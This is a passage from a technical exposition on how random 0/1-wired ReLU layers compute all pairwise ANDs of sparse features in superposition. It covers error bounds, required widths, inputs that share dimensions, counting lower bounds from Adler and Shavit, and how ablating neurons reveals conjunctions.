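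The last form grows more slowly with m but faster as ε shrinks. The exponent rises from two to three because smaller errors require more shared neurons per pair, whereas the 1/ε² rate assumes that number stays fixed. A third feature that connects to any of a pair's n shared neurons must connect to at least one, which adds at least 1/n to the read-off. The rule p = log²m/√d gives each pair about log⁴m shared neurons, so some third feature will add at least about 1/log⁴m however wide the layer is, at least until the width reaches about m² and every pair could have its own neuron. The rule therefore cannot deliver errors much below 1/log⁴m. Reducing the error further requires the number of shared neurons per pair to grow in proportion to 1/ε, which adds the third factor of 1/ε. The forum post uses the same rule for p and states its error as O(1/log²m), a bound that does not shrink as the layer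 gets wider.

### Constants, small m and the best possible width

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for large enough m, without specifying how large, and its proof shows that a random draw almost always finds them. With the constants used above, the bound on the triples at width log⁸m/ε² becomes useful only when log m exceeds about 36/ε, which for ε = 0.1 means more than 10¹⁵⁶ features. The threshold is this high mostly because the proof keeps every triple count within one and a half times its mean, although the error could be larger by a factor of log²m and still be within the allowed limit. Letting the triple counts rise as far as the error allows would greatly lower the threshold. The guarantee for 192 s³ log m/ε³ neurons has no such threshold, though for small m this width is larger than one neuron per pair.

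The expression log⁸m/ε² also doesn't give a number of neurons, because big-O notation omits a constant factor. Even changing from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies log⁸m by about 19. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that the result needs a separate analysis at finite width before anyone can use it to estimate resources.

Some of the remaining slack comes from the union bound, which adds the probabilities of separate failures. This sum is too high when failures tend to happen together, as they do when many pairs share a feature. *The Ball and the Box* measures this effect in a related model, in which each output applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the entries of one compressed random vector, and the width is the number of dimensions of that vector rather than a number of neurons. Suppose the thresholds sit midway between the values for one and two active features, and s grows more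 slowly than any power of m. Then the vector needs about 16s log m dimensions for the expected number of wrong ANDs to vanish, which is the figure the union bound gives, but only about 8s log m for all the ANDs to be correct with probability close to one. The best threshold lowers these figures to 4s log m and 2s log m, which still differ by a factor of two. Triple counts in the universal-AND layer overlap in a similar way, so a sharper analysis may well reduce the constant 192.

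The width must grow as the third power of s/ε, at least for random 0/1 wiring with the plain average as the read-off. Suppose every error is below ε and m is large. Every pair then has at least s − 1 other features that each connect to one or more of its n shared neurons. Turning these on along with one feature of the pair gives an error of at least (s − 1)/n, so n must exceed (s − 1)/ε. The fraction of a pair's shared neurons that a third feature connects to averages about p over all third features, so the s − 1 largest fractions add up to at least about (s − 1)p. Turning on those s − 1 features with one of the pair gives an error equal to that sum or larger, so p must be below about ε/(s − 1). Since an average pair shares p²d neurons, d must be at least about (s − 1)³/ε³. For this wiring and read-off, the width of 192 s³ log m/ε³ is therefore within a constant times log m of the smallest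 possible.

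## How sparse the inputs must be and how wide the layer

For m = 10,000 features with at most s = 3 on, and an allowed error of ε = ¼, the guaranteed width of 192 s³ log m/ε³ is about 3.1 million neurons, or one for every 16 pairs of features. Analyzing one layer directly gives much smaller widths and shows which read-offs go wrong. These calculations are not in the paper.

### Ten thousand features and 20,000 neurons

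With m = 10,000, d = 20,000, p = 0.05 and s = 3, each neuron connects to about 500 features. Each pair of features shares about 50 neurons, of which 2.5 on average also connect to any given third feature. The layer has one neuron for every 2,500 pairs.

When three features are on, they form three active pairs, and about 145 of the 20,000 neurons have a positive output. The 49,995,000 read-offs then fall into three groups:

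| Features of the pair that are on | Number of pairs | True AND | Mean read-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 1 | 1.05 |
| One | 29,991 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 49,965,006 | 0 | 0.007 |

Each of these errors is small, but they all have the same sign, so a later neuron that added up all the read-offs would get about 371,000 instead of 3. Almost all of that total would come from pairs with neither feature on.

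### Typical errors and the worst error

Errors vary around these means. Suppose a pair shares exactly 50 neurons and one of its features is on. The other two active features have 100 possible connections to those neurons, each present with probability 0.05, and the error is the number of connections present divided by 50. This error averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.044. An error above ¼ requires at least 13 connections, which has a probability of about 0.0015. Across all pairs, some of which share fewer than 50 neurons, roughly 50 of the 49,995,000 read-offs are wrong by more than ¼ on a typical input. The baseline estimate is wrong by exactly ¼ for every pair on every input.

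The layer is far better than the baseline on average but worse in the worst case. For a pair that shares 50 neurons, about seven or eight of the other 9,998 features connect to nine or more of those neurons. If two of these features are on along with one feature of the pair, the pair's read-off has an error of at least 18/50, or 0.36. Nearly every pair has some input like this, where its error is larger than the baseline's.

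Pairs that share few neurons have even larger errors. The average pair shares 50 neurons, but we can expect about 37 pairs to share only 20. For roughly ten of these, one outside feature connects to seven of the 20 shared neurons and another connects to six, giving an error of 13/20, or 0.65. The largest error in the layer is probably a little above 0.7.

This layer therefore fails to represent the universal AND with ε = ¼, or even with ε = 0.6, despite a typical error of 0.10 or less. A cutoff at 1 still almost certainly distinguishes true ANDs from false ones for every pair on every allowed input, because read-offs never fall below the true value and an error as large as 1 is very unlikely anywhere in the layer. But the baseline can do that too, and later neurons that add several ANDs together need smaller errors.

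### The width for a uniform error of ¼

To find how many neurons keep every error below ¼, we can fix a pair and two other features, then turn on those two along with one feature of the pair. If t is the number of the two other features that connect to a given neuron the pair shares, the error exceeds ¼ exactly when the sum of t − ¼ over the shared neurons is positive. For any x > 1, the probability of a positive sum is at most the mean of x raised to that sum, as in the derivation of Chernoff bounds.

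A shared neuron multiplies this mean by (1 − p + px)² x^(−¼). At p = 0.05 this factor is smallest when x is about 2.71, where it equals 0.918. Since a neuron is shared with probability p², the bound over all d neurons is

(1 − 0.0816p²)^d ≈ e^(−0.0816p²d).

With d = 200,000, each pair shares 500 neurons on average, and the bound for one choice of the pair and the two other features is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ such choices, so by the union bound, the chance that any error exceeds ¼ is at most about 0.005. Inputs with both or neither of the pair's features on add almost nothing to this. Below about 174,000 neurons, the union bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

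So about 200,000 neurons are enough. That is ten times as many as in the example, but still 1/250 of the number of pairs. Changing p would hardly help, since the best value, about 0.055, reduces the number of neurons by only 1%. Subtracting ⅛ from every read-off then leaves a worst-case error of ⅛, which is half the baseline's.

Smaller errors require a much wider layer, because the width grows as 1/ε³. For ten thousand features, keeping every error below 0.1 takes about 3.2 million neurons with p near 0.02. At an error of about 0.04, the calculation gives 50 million neurons, as many as there are pairs. For more accuracy than that, it is better to give each pair its own neuron, which computes every conjunction exactly.

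### When more features are on

With one feature of the pair on and p = 0.05, the mean error of (s − 1)p reaches 1 when 21 features are on, so that the average read-off for an absent AND equals the ideal value for a present one. Part of this error is predictable. If every input had exactly 21 active features, one could choose a constant to subtract, and a factor to multiply by, that suited that number. The last column of the table shows how far the mean read-offs would still be from 0, 0 and 1 after the best such adjustment:

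| Features on | Mean read-off, neither on | One on | Both on | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.40 | 0.13 |
| 21 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 1.58 | 2.45 | 3.40 | 0.24 |

The read-off increases by 0.95 throughout when we go from one active feature to both, while the increase when we go from neither to one grows from 0.09 to 0.87. Once the two increases are equal, the read-off is a linear function of x + y, so its error cannot be lower than the baseline's ¼.

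This happens because the ReLU changes a neuron's total less often as more features turn on. It changes only negative totals, and a neuron's total is negative only when none of its connected features is on. The probability of this is (1 − p)^s, which falls from 0.86 with three features on to 0.34 with 21 and 0.08 with 50. The difference between the two steps in the table is exactly this probability. With 50 features on, the layer is close to a linear function of its inputs.

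Trained networks seem to reach a similar limit. *Compressed Computation* trained networks on the universal AND with 100 features. When about ten or more features were active at once, some of the networks learned roughly 0.4(x + y) for each pair, a purely additive estimate like the baseline. This happened especially when the networks had no more neurons than features.

Subtracting a constant also requires every input to have the same number of active features, because a constant that suits ten active features is too large for three. The network could carry the sum of the inputs past the layer and use it to adjust the correction, but the correction would then depend on a value the layer does not provide.

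The rest of the error is scatter, which comes from the particular connections that the active features happen to have. For a pair with one feature on, its standard deviation over random draws of the weights is about

√((s − 1)(1 − p)/(pd)).

In the example layer, the scatter is 0.044 with three features on and 0.14 with 21. *Compressed Computation* finds the same dependence in an approximate analysis that treats the interference as noise with variance proportional to s/(pd). A constant correction can't remove the scatter, because it differs between pairs and between inputs, but using four times as many neurons would halve it.

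Widening the layer without changing p does not change the means in the table, which depend only on s and p. At 200,000 neurons, the scatter with 21 features on would fall to 0.044, but the error in the means would still be 0.20. Only a smaller p would reduce that error, and a smaller p requires a wider layer.

The calculation for a uniform error of ¼ extends to larger s, with p reduced to about 0.1/(s − 1). For ten thousand features it gives these widths:

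| Most features on at once | Neurons for a uniform error of ¼ | Pairs per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 1.1 million | 44 |
| 10 | 9.7 million | 5 |
| 17 | 46 million | 1.1 |

At s = 18 the calculated width exceeds the number of pairs. The calculated widths are sufficient, but narrower layers may also work. The lower bound of about (s − 1)³/ε³ neurons rules out using fewer neurons than pairs only when s is above roughly 90, so the true limit on s for this kind of layer is somewhere between 18 and roughly 90.

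### What the sparsity assumption requires

The theorem assumes that at most s features are on in every allowed input, which is a much stronger condition than an average of s. If each of the ten thousand features is on independently, with an average of three on at a time, about 35% of inputs have more than three on. The smallest cap that fewer than one input in a million exceeds is 14. A uniform error of ¼ at s = 14 takes about 26 million neurons instead of 200,000, which removes nearly all of the saving. A far narrower layer is enough if a few errors are acceptable on inputs with unusually many features on, but the theorem does not describe that layer's errors on those inputs.

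Within the cap, the theorem makes no assumption about which features occur together, which matters because features in real data are often correlated. If two features with unusually many connections to a pair's shared neurons tend to occur with one feature of that pair, the read-off will often be wrong. An average over random inputs would not predict this, but the worst-case bound covers it.

The main theorem keeps s fixed as the number of features m grows, so how large m must be for the theorem to hold may depend on s. The appendix of Hänni and colleagues' paper lets s grow with m for a related layer, which uses signed weights and computes a chosen set of about m ANDs. In that layer, s may grow as a power of m, as long as it grows more slowly than √m, and the read-off error is of order s/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

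The guarantee is weaker in that setting, though. When s grows as a power of m, there are too many inputs for the paper's union bound to show that one random draw of the weights works for all of them, so the guarantee holds only for each input separately. The triple-count proof for the 0/1 layer covers every input at any s, but the width it requires grows as s³. With ε fixed, this width exceeds the number of pairs once s grows faster than m^(2/3).

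The theorem holds even when all features are equally important, and the random wiring of the universal-AND layer treats them all alike. Hänni and colleagues point out that earlier toy models of superposition relied on features of declining importance, which determined which ones the network represented well.

### Dense features and features that are not boolean

A few dense features are enough to spoil the layer for all the others. If 100 of the ten thousand features are each on half the time, about 50 of them are on in a typical input, and at p = 0.05 they alone make the layer nearly linear. This affects pairs of sparse features too, because the neurons they share also connect to the dense ones.

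A dense feature that is on 99% of the time is easy to handle, because a builder can replace it with its absence, which is sparse. Features that are on about half the time are harder. A builder could leave them out of the random wiring and give each of the 4,950 pairs among them its own neuron, but that leaves 990,000 pairs of one dense and one sparse feature. Giving each of these its own neuron would take nearly five times the 200,000 neurons needed for the sparse features at s = 3.

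How much this matters for real networks depends on how many of their features are sparse. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction are, and suggest that networks may partly use more compositional representations with dense features.

They also say their theory does not cover continuous features or discrete features with more than two values. The bias of −1 cancels exactly one active feature of strength 1, so other strengths can give wrong outputs. If a feature has strength 3 and is on by itself, every neuron connected to it outputs at least 2, and all 9,999 of its pairs appear to be present. If two features each have strength ½, a neuron connected to both outputs 0, the same as when both are absent. For strengths x and y between 0 and 1, the layer computes max(0, x + y − 1) plus interference. The first term equals the product xy only when x or y is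 0 or 1.

A feature with ten possible values can be replaced by ten boolean features, one for each value, but exactly one of the ten is then on for any input. With a hundred such features, 100 boolean features are on in every input, unless most of the hundred have a default value that needs no boolean feature. Continuous features can be encoded this way only by rounding them into ranges.

### The size at which the layer starts to save neurons

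The paper's formula gives much larger widths than these calculations. With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and ε = ¼, the width log⁸m/ε² is about 830 million for ten thousand features, more than 16 times the number of pairs. The width is smaller than the number of pairs only above about 99,000 features.

The paper's rule for the connection probability, p = log²m/√d, has the same problem at practical sizes. For 10,000 features and 20,000 neurons, it gives p = 0.60. If one feature of a pair is on, two other active features would add 1.2 to the read-off on average. For the same number of features, the rule gives a probability greater than 1 when the layer has fewer than about 7,200 neurons.

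A commenter on the original forum post raised this difficulty, asking how to set p for inputs of dimension 100. For m = 100, log²m is about 21, so the rule gives p = 2.1 with 100 neurons. The commenter suggested that p would become reasonable only with close to 2,000 neurons. With 2,000 neurons p is still 0.47, and 100 features form only 4,950 pairs.

The construction's designers replied that they had designed it for its behaviour in the limit of large networks and did not claim that it performs well at any particular size. They had not tried hard to optimise it even in that limit, and their formulas leave out constant factors that would matter at finite size. They also did not expect real networks to use weights of exactly 0 and 1, and thought that a real network probably does something messier and perhaps substantially more efficient.

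The constants can be improved. With three features on and p near 0.055, the calculation for a uniform error of ¼ breaks even with one neuron per pair at about 530 features instead of 99,000. An input with 100 features is still below that point, and the same calculation gives about 110,000 neurons for it, 22 times as many as one neuron per pair.

A less demanding standard does not help much at that size. With 100 features, 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each pair shares about ten neurons. When three features are on, including one of the pair, the read-off for the absent AND averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so errors above the baseline's ¼ are common. *Compressed Computation* trained networks with the same number of features and neurons, also with three features on. The networks learned dense weights, with every neuron contributing to every read-off, rather than the sparse 0/1 wiring.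 This gives some support to the authors' guess about real networks.

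## Inputs that share dimensions, and lower bounds on width

So far each feature has had its own input coordinate. A layer in the middle of a network may have no such luxury, because earlier layers may store more features than there are dimensions. Each feature k then arrives as a direction φₖ, a list of d₀ numbers, and the layer receives the sum of the directions of the active features:

x = b₁φ₁ + b₂φ₂ + … + bₘφₘ,

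where bₖ is 1 if feature k is on and 0 otherwise. When m is larger than d₀, some of the directions have to overlap. The task is the same as before.

### Reading the features before wiring them

Hänni and colleagues keep the random 0/1 wiring and put a read-off in front of it. They take directions of length 1 that are nearly at right angles to one another. The dot product φₖ · x is then an estimate of bₖ. Feature k contributes 1 to it if it is on, and every other active feature j contributes the overlap φₖ · φⱼ. With these read-offs as the rows of a matrix R, the layer becomes

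a(x) = ReLU(WRx − 1),

where W is the 0/1 matrix from before. The product WR is a single matrix with d rows and d₀ columns, so the read-off needs no extra layer. Row i is the sum of the directions of all features wired to neuron i.

If the read-offs were exact, this layer would be the same as the earlier one. But two features with random directions overlap by about 1/√d₀, which is 0.01 when d₀ = 10,000, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. With three features on, the estimate for an absent feature is off by about 0.017, which would hardly matter by itself.

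But a neuron adds up the estimates for all the features it is connected to, including the inactive ones. With a million features and p = 0.05, it is connected to 50,000. That many errors of 0.017 with random signs add up to about 3.9, positive or negative, while an active feature adds only 1. In the basis-aligned layer, inactive features contributed exactly zero, so its width hardly depended on m.

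### Counting the noise

In general, a neuron is wired to about pm features, and each of the s active features disturbs each of those estimates by about 1/√d₀. With random signs, the noise in the neuron's total has a standard deviation of about

σ = √(pms/d₀).

This stays below a constant only if pm is at most about d₀/s. A smaller p allows more features, but as before, p cannot fall much below 1/√d. With p near that minimum, the layer can handle at most about d₀√d/s features, ignoring logarithms. When the input has as many dimensions as the layer has neurons and s is fixed, this limit is about d^1.5, so m features need a width of about m^(2/3).

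The noise causes errors even when it is well below 1. If exactly one feature of a pair is on and no other active feature interferes, every neuron the pair shares has a total of exactly 0 before noise. The ReLU then passes the positive half of the noise and blocks the negative half, so the average output is about 0.4σ instead of 0. Averaging over more shared neurons does not remove this error. A bias of −1.5 would lower these totals to −0.5, but, as described above, a third active feature would then interfere twice as strongly after rescaling.

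The width is also smaller than the number of features, m, only when m is large. The following figures are not in the paper. With three active features, an average of 50 shared neurons per pair and a noise of σ = 0.1, the width is about 165 m^(2/3), which is below m only when there are more than about 4.5 million features. A billion features would need about 165 million neurons and the same number of input dimensions.

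### Which rate holds

The paper gives three different widths for this problem, ignoring logarithmic factors. The abstract gives m^(2/3). Theorem 2, which covers inputs in superposition, gives √m/ε². Corollary 4 allows m to be any fixed power of d, so the width can be m^c for any c above zero.

The noise count supports the abstract but not a width of √m, at least by the route in the proof sketch of Theorem 2. According to the sketch, multiplying the 0/1 matrix by the read-offs, as above, and carefully tracking the errors gives a width of √m. At that width m = d², so with p near 1/√d each neuron is connected to about d^1.5 features. Errors of 1/√d on each feature add up to about d^(1/4), which grows with the layer's width. For 10¹² features and a million neurons, the noise is about 32, even with only one feature on and the logarithmic factors left out.

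Better directions would not fix the sketch. The table of all read-off values, RΦ, where Φ has the directions as its columns, is an m × m matrix of rank at most d₀. Its diagonal entries are 1 because each feature is read off correctly. The squared entries of a rank-r matrix sum to at least its squared trace divided by r, so those of RΦ sum to at least m²/d₀. The diagonal contributes only m to that sum. When m is much larger than d₀, the other entries therefore have a root-mean-square size of at least about 1/√d₀, which random directions already achieve. Wiring drawn independently of the directions will have errors of this size whatever the directions are.

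The paper's appendix derives √m another way, by applying a theorem about chosen lists of ANDs to all pairs among a smaller set of about √m features, which gives a list of about m entries. But the layer in that theorem connects each AND to about √d neurons, so each neuron sums errors from about m/√d ANDs. This again limits the list to about d^1.5 entries. A set of M features has about M²/2 pairs, so the limit implies a width of about M^(4/3), which is larger than M. Theorem 6 also combines a width of √m with an error of m^(−1/3), which is what 1/√d would be at the other rate, d = m^(2/3).

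Even so, Theorem 2 is true as stated, because it only claims that some encoding of the features exists. If the builder may choose the encoding, a much smaller width is enough. The argument, which is not in the paper, takes one step: use the columns of the 0/1 wiring matrix W as the feature directions. The input is then x = Wb, where b lists which features are on, and the layer only has to compute

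a(x) = ReLU(x − 1).

These are exactly the activations of the basis-aligned layer, so the earlier read-offs and error bounds still apply. For fixed s and ε, the width grows only as a power of log m. Dividing the columns by a common factor gives them length 1, and multiplying the layer's weights by the same factor keeps the activations unchanged.

The input in this scheme is a proper representation in superposition. Feature k can be read by averaging the coordinates where its column has a 1, which gives bₖ plus about p for each other active feature. For a million features with at most three on and p = 0.05, the calculation used earlier for a uniform error of ¼ gives about 290,000 neurons, so the million features fit into that many dimensions. A feature that is off reads about 0.15 on average when three others are on, and the error is very unlikely to reach 0.2 for any feature on any allowed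 input. With random directions in the same number of dimensions and the same wiring, the noise at each neuron would be about 0.7.

So sharing dimensions is not expensive in itself. The expense comes from directions that somebody fixed without regard to the wiring.

| Input | Layer | Width for all pairs, up to powers of log m |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has its own coordinate | 0/1 wiring | constant |
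| Directions given, nearly orthogonal | read-offs, then independent 0/1 wiring | m^(2/3) |
| Directions chosen to match the wiring | ReLU(x − 1) | constant |
| Directions given, nearly orthogonal | dense Gaussian weights | m^c for any c > 0 |

The last row is Corollary 4, which a later section covers. It relies on a layer whose neurons are not designed to read individual features, so inactive features add no noise.

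### Noise that does not average out

A commenter on the original forum post objected that the count relies heavily on the errors having independent signs. If all the errors at a neuron had the same sign, their sum would grow in proportion to the number of connections instead of its square root, and the neuron could connect to only about √d₀ features. With p near 1/√d and d₀ = d, the number of features could not exceed about d, so the layer would gain nothing from sharing dimensions.

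The commenter pointed out that the errors are random only over the draw of the directions and the wiring. That draw happens once per network, so a given input gets the same noise every time. For example, the commenter imagined features whose directions all lie on one side of some set of hyperplanes, so that they tend to overlap positively. A layer would have trouble computing the ANDs within such a group.

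For random directions, the effect is limited. At a given neuron on a given input, the noise is close to a normal random variable with standard deviation σ, so the chance that it exceeds λσ in size is at most about 2e^(−λ²/2). With a million features, three of them on, and a million neurons, there are about 1.7 × 10²³ combinations of input and neuron. By the union bound, the noise is unlikely to exceed about eleven times σ at any of them. So one random draw of directions can work for every sparse input if the layer is wider by a logarithmic factor. That factor is large in practice, because cutting σ by a factor of eleven takes a layer about 25 times as wide.

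The effect in the hyperplane example is also small for random directions. Two random directions on the same side of a hyperplane through the origin overlap by 2/(πd₀) on average, far less than the typical overlap of 1/√d₀. Requiring them to be on the same side of k perpendicular hyperplanes multiplies this average by k, but each hyperplane also halves the group, so the group is empty after about log₂m hyperplanes.

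The objection is stronger when the directions come from an earlier layer. The commenter noted that the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the features it computes overlap positively. This is the familiar interference in the universal-AND layer. With features 1 and 3 on, the read-off for every AND that involves just one of them is too high by about p. With p near 1/√d, each error is about as large as a random overlap, but the errors all have the same sign. In the example layer with 20,000 neurons and three features on, read-offs for pairs with one active feature average 0.10. Ten of these read-offs would raise the total of a next-layer neuron wired to them by 1, enough to cancel its bias.

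After discussing this with one of the post's authors, the commenter reported that adjusting the bias can help, but that ANDs sharing a feature would still overlap positively. The commenter thought this might make it hard to implement a general recipe for multi-step computations.

Hänni and colleagues give a partial answer in the appendix of the later paper. In their layer for chosen ANDs, each connection has weight +1 or −1 with equal probability. A neuron therefore adds some errors and subtracts others. Because the signs are independent of the errors, its noise grows with the square root of the number of connections, even if every error is positive. However, only a quarter of the neurons wired to both features of a pair have weight +1 on both, and only these can be used to read off the pair's AND. Hänni and colleagues also put error-correcting layers between AND layers, and prove that a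 network of width about m^(2/3)s² can emulate circuits of polynomial depth on nearly all sparse inputs.

Because the result holds for nearly all sparse inputs rather than all of them, it only partly answers the objection. The inputs a network receives in practice are not a random sample of sparse inputs, and they could include the exceptions. The remedy also requires someone to draw fresh signs for each layer. Training adjusts all the layers together, and the proof does not imply that the resulting signs would be independent of the errors from earlier layers.

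### A lower bound by counting

The results so far show that certain widths are enough. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound. For a network that computes m′ outputs, such as m′ chosen ANDs, describing the parameters takes at least order m′ log m′ bits. If each parameter takes a constant number of bits, the network needs at least order m′ log m′ parameters. A network with a fixed number of layers, each with d neurons and a d × d weight matrix, has order d² parameters, so it needs at least order √(m′ log m′) neurons. Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most order d²/log d outputs.

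The proof works by counting tasks. Suppose one architecture can carry out any of N tasks, depending on its parameters. Different tasks need different parameter settings, and there are fewer than 2^B bit strings shorter than B bits, so almost all the tasks need parameters of about log₂N bits or more. Adler and Shavit present the argument in terms of sending a message. The sender encodes the message as a choice of task and transmits only the parameters. The receiver runs the network on every input to identify the task, and so recovers the message. If the parameters were usually shorter than the message, this would compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

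For ANDs, the proof fixes a list of m′ pairs and takes as its family all m′! orders in which the outputs can appear. Distinguishing these orders takes log₂(m′!) bits, or about m′ log₂m′ − 1.44m′, which gives the bound. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per parameter, that is 2.3 million parameters, or one square matrix for about 1,520 neurons.

The test inputs in this argument have just two features on, with one input for each pair on the list. Sparser inputs would therefore not get around the bound, since every AND is 0 when fewer than two features are on. Adler and Shavit leave out the other two-feature inputs because, if the list covered only a small fraction of all pairs, a network that always output zeros would be right on nearly every two-feature input.

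Allowing mistakes does not lower the bound much either. Suppose the network may be permanently wrong on a fraction ε < ½ of the test inputs. Adler and Shavit then use only orderings that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, and there are at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! of these. The receiver chooses the ordering closest to what the network computes, as in an error-correcting code, and the bound is still of order m′ log m′.

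### Why the universal AND escapes it

The universal-AND layer appears to break this bound. A million features have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which require about 1.9 × 10¹³ bits by the ordering argument. The layer with 290,000 neurons has only 2.9 × 10¹¹ one-bit weights, too few by a factor of more than sixty. The gap is even larger in the limit of large m, because the bound for all pairs is of order m√(log m) neurons, while the layer's width is only a power of log m.

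There is no contradiction, because the bound concerns a network that can realise every task in a large family, while the AND of all pairs is one fixed task. In an earlier version of the paper, Adler and Shavit write that the theorem does not bound a network designed to compute one specific function. In their model such a network would need no parameters, since its weights could count as part of the architecture. In the newer version, they also write that the theorem gives no bound for any particular function in the family.

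Adler and Shavit note that the original construction outperforms their lower bound, and they explain that its inputs and outputs are not in superposition, which makes the problem easier. That cannot fully explain this, because they also say their bound holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. The main reason is that the same layer serves every selection and every ordering of the ANDs.

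Their variant for unordered outputs makes this plain. If only the set of ANDs matters and not their order, a task is a choice of m′ pairs out of the m(m − 1)/2 available. Without errors, the bound is then at least

m′ log₂( m(m − 1)/(2m′) ) bits.

When m′ is half the number of pairs, this is m′ bits. When m′ equals the number of pairs, only one set is possible, so the bound is zero.

The network still has to store which outputs were chosen and in what order. In the universal-AND construction, this information is in the read-off vectors, which are part of the next layer's weights. Suppose the next layer has d₂ neurons and must receive m′ chosen ANDs in some fixed encoding. The d₂ × d weights between the two layers must then encode the choice, so if each weight has a constant number of bits, d₂d must be at least of order m′ log m′. If the universal-AND layer is narrow, with d only a power of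 log m, then d₂ must be nearly as large as m′ for the next layer to receive an arbitrary set of ANDs. If the two widths are equal, the inequality gives the counting bound again.

The rank argument used above for the encoding still gives a weaker lower bound for the fixed task. For each pair, there is an input with only that pair on, and a table can list the value of every read-off on every such input. The table has rank at most d + 1, where the 1 allows for constants in the read-offs. Its diagonal entries are at least 1 − ε, and its other entries are at most ε in absolute value. For large m, d must therefore be at least about (1 − ε)²/ε² − 1, whatever the layer's weights, which is 80 neurons for an error of 0.1. This bound grows as 1/ε², whereas the width needed by random 0/1 wiring with a plain average grows as 1/ε³.

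### Networks that nearly reach the bound

For chosen lists of ANDs, Adler and Shavit also give a construction whose width is within a factor of about √(log m′) of their lower bound. It uses order √m′ · log m′ neurons and m′ log²m′ parameters, with a constant number of layers. One version of their abstract puts the logarithm under the square root, which would make the two bounds equal, but the body of the paper and the conference abstract both give √m′ · log m′.

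The input encoding is a random 0/1 matrix, similar to the wiring matrix used as an encoding above. The network reads a feature by averaging the coordinates where that feature has a 1. The next step depends on how many ANDs each feature takes part in, which Adler and Shavit call the feature's influence.

Low-influence features, which each appear in at most m′^(1/4) ANDs (ten when m′ = 10,000), use output channels. Each AND on the list gets its own random set of neurons. Both of its features connect to every neuron in the set with weight 1, and the bias is −1. The sets for different ANDs overlap only slightly. A feature in thousands of ANDs would connect to so many neurons that it would interfere with most of the other ANDs.

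For features that take part in many ANDs, the network uses input channels (the universal-AND wiring), because one set of neurons can serve all of a feature's ANDs. This wiring would waste neurons on a feature that takes part in only one or two. ANDs that combine a low-influence and a high-influence feature need a third method, which includes a gate that detects when two high-influence features are on together.

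After computing the ANDs, the network decodes them and re-encodes them with a new random 0/1 matrix. More neurons then round values near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1. The output has the same form as the input, so another round of ANDs can follow. For a list of m′ ANDs with inputs and outputs in superposition, this construction needs fewer neurons than the m′^(2/3) that Adler and Shavit attribute to Hänni and colleagues.

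The main construction assumes that at most two features are on at once. Allowing up to v features multiplies the width by a factor of order v2^v log m. With ten features on, v2^v is 10,240, while the s³ in the width of the universal-AND layer is 1,000.

Some sparsity assumption is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report Ryan Williams's observation that if a single layer could compute chosen ANDs correctly on all inputs, sparse or not, with noticeably fewer than m′/log m′ neurons, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. This conjecture is a standard assumption in complexity theory about how long it takes to find two vectors at right angles in a large collection.

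## Why no neuron stands for one conjunction

In the example layer with 10,000 features and 20,000 neurons, a neuron connected to 500 features is connected to both features in 124,750 pairs, and each pair shares about 50 neurons. The paper does not include the calculations below for this layer.

Suppose we use one neuron to detect one of its pairs. Its output is positive whenever both features are on, so it never misses the pair, but nearly all of its positive outputs are false positives. A positive output shows only that at least two of the neuron's 500 features are on. On random inputs with three features on, the output is positive about 0.7% of the time, and the chosen pair is on in only about one in 120,000 of those cases. Across all inputs with three features on, the pair is on in about one in 17 million, so a positive output makes the pair about 138 times as likely but still very unlikely.

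A few neurons quickly narrow down the pair. Two neurons that both connect to features 1 and 2 share about 25 other features. Three share about 1.25 others, and four share about 0.06. If the same pair activates all four, it is almost certainly 1 and 2. The read-off averages all 50 shared neurons because other active features may have activated some of them.

### Deleting neurons

Researchers often test what a neuron does by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero and looking for changes elsewhere. Ablating one neuron in this layer changes nothing on 99.3% of inputs with three features on, because the neuron's output was already zero. On the rest, its output is usually 1, so ablating it lowers the read-off for each of its 124,750 pairs by 1/50.

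If only features 1 and 2 are active, deleting the neuron lowers the read-off for 1 AND 2 from 1 to 0.98. The neuron's other 124,749 read-offs also fall by 0.02, which slightly improves them because their correct value is 0. A researcher who ranked neurons by how much deleting each one damages this AND would find only small effects, spread across 50 neurons.

Now delete all 50 neurons that features 1 and 2 share:

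| Pair | Number of such pairs | Neurons deleted, on average | Average share of read-off lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 50 | 100% |
| 1 or 2 with another feature | 19,996 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Two other features | 49,975,003 | 0.125 | 0.25% |

The read-off for 1 AND 2 is now zero on every input, while the rest of the layer works almost as before. About 88% of the pairs in the last row lose no neurons, and most of the others lose one, a 2% loss. Losses vary more in the middle row. Seven or eight features happen to connect to nine or more of the 50 deleted neurons, and their ANDs with 1 or 2 lose about 16%.

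We can remove 1 AND 2 with less damage by keeping the 50 neurons and subtracting their average output from each. Like deleting the neurons, this makes the read-off for 1 AND 2 zero on every input. If only 1 and 2 are on, all 50 neurons output 1, so subtracting the average reduces them all to 0. If 1 and 3 are on instead, only two or three of the 50 have a positive output, and the average is about 0.05. The subtraction then lowers the read-off for 1 AND 3 by about 0.3%, compared with 5% when we deleted the neurons.

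### A direction and the weights behind it

The subtraction removes a direction in the layer's activation space, which has 20,000 dimensions, one per neuron. The read-off vector for 1 AND 2 points equally along 50 of those axes. The cosine of the angle between two read-off vectors is the number of neurons they share divided by about 50. This gives p = 0.05 for two pairs that share a feature and p² = 0.0025 for two pairs that don't, or angles of about 87.1 and 89.9 degrees. The ablation losses in the table are the same numbers because they also come from counting shared neurons.

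In 20,000 dimensions, 49,995,000 directions cannot all be at right angles. Their root-mean-square overlap must be at least about 0.0071, by the rank argument used above for feature encodings. The random wiring has an overlap of about 0.0076, so it spreads the conjunctions out almost as evenly as possible.

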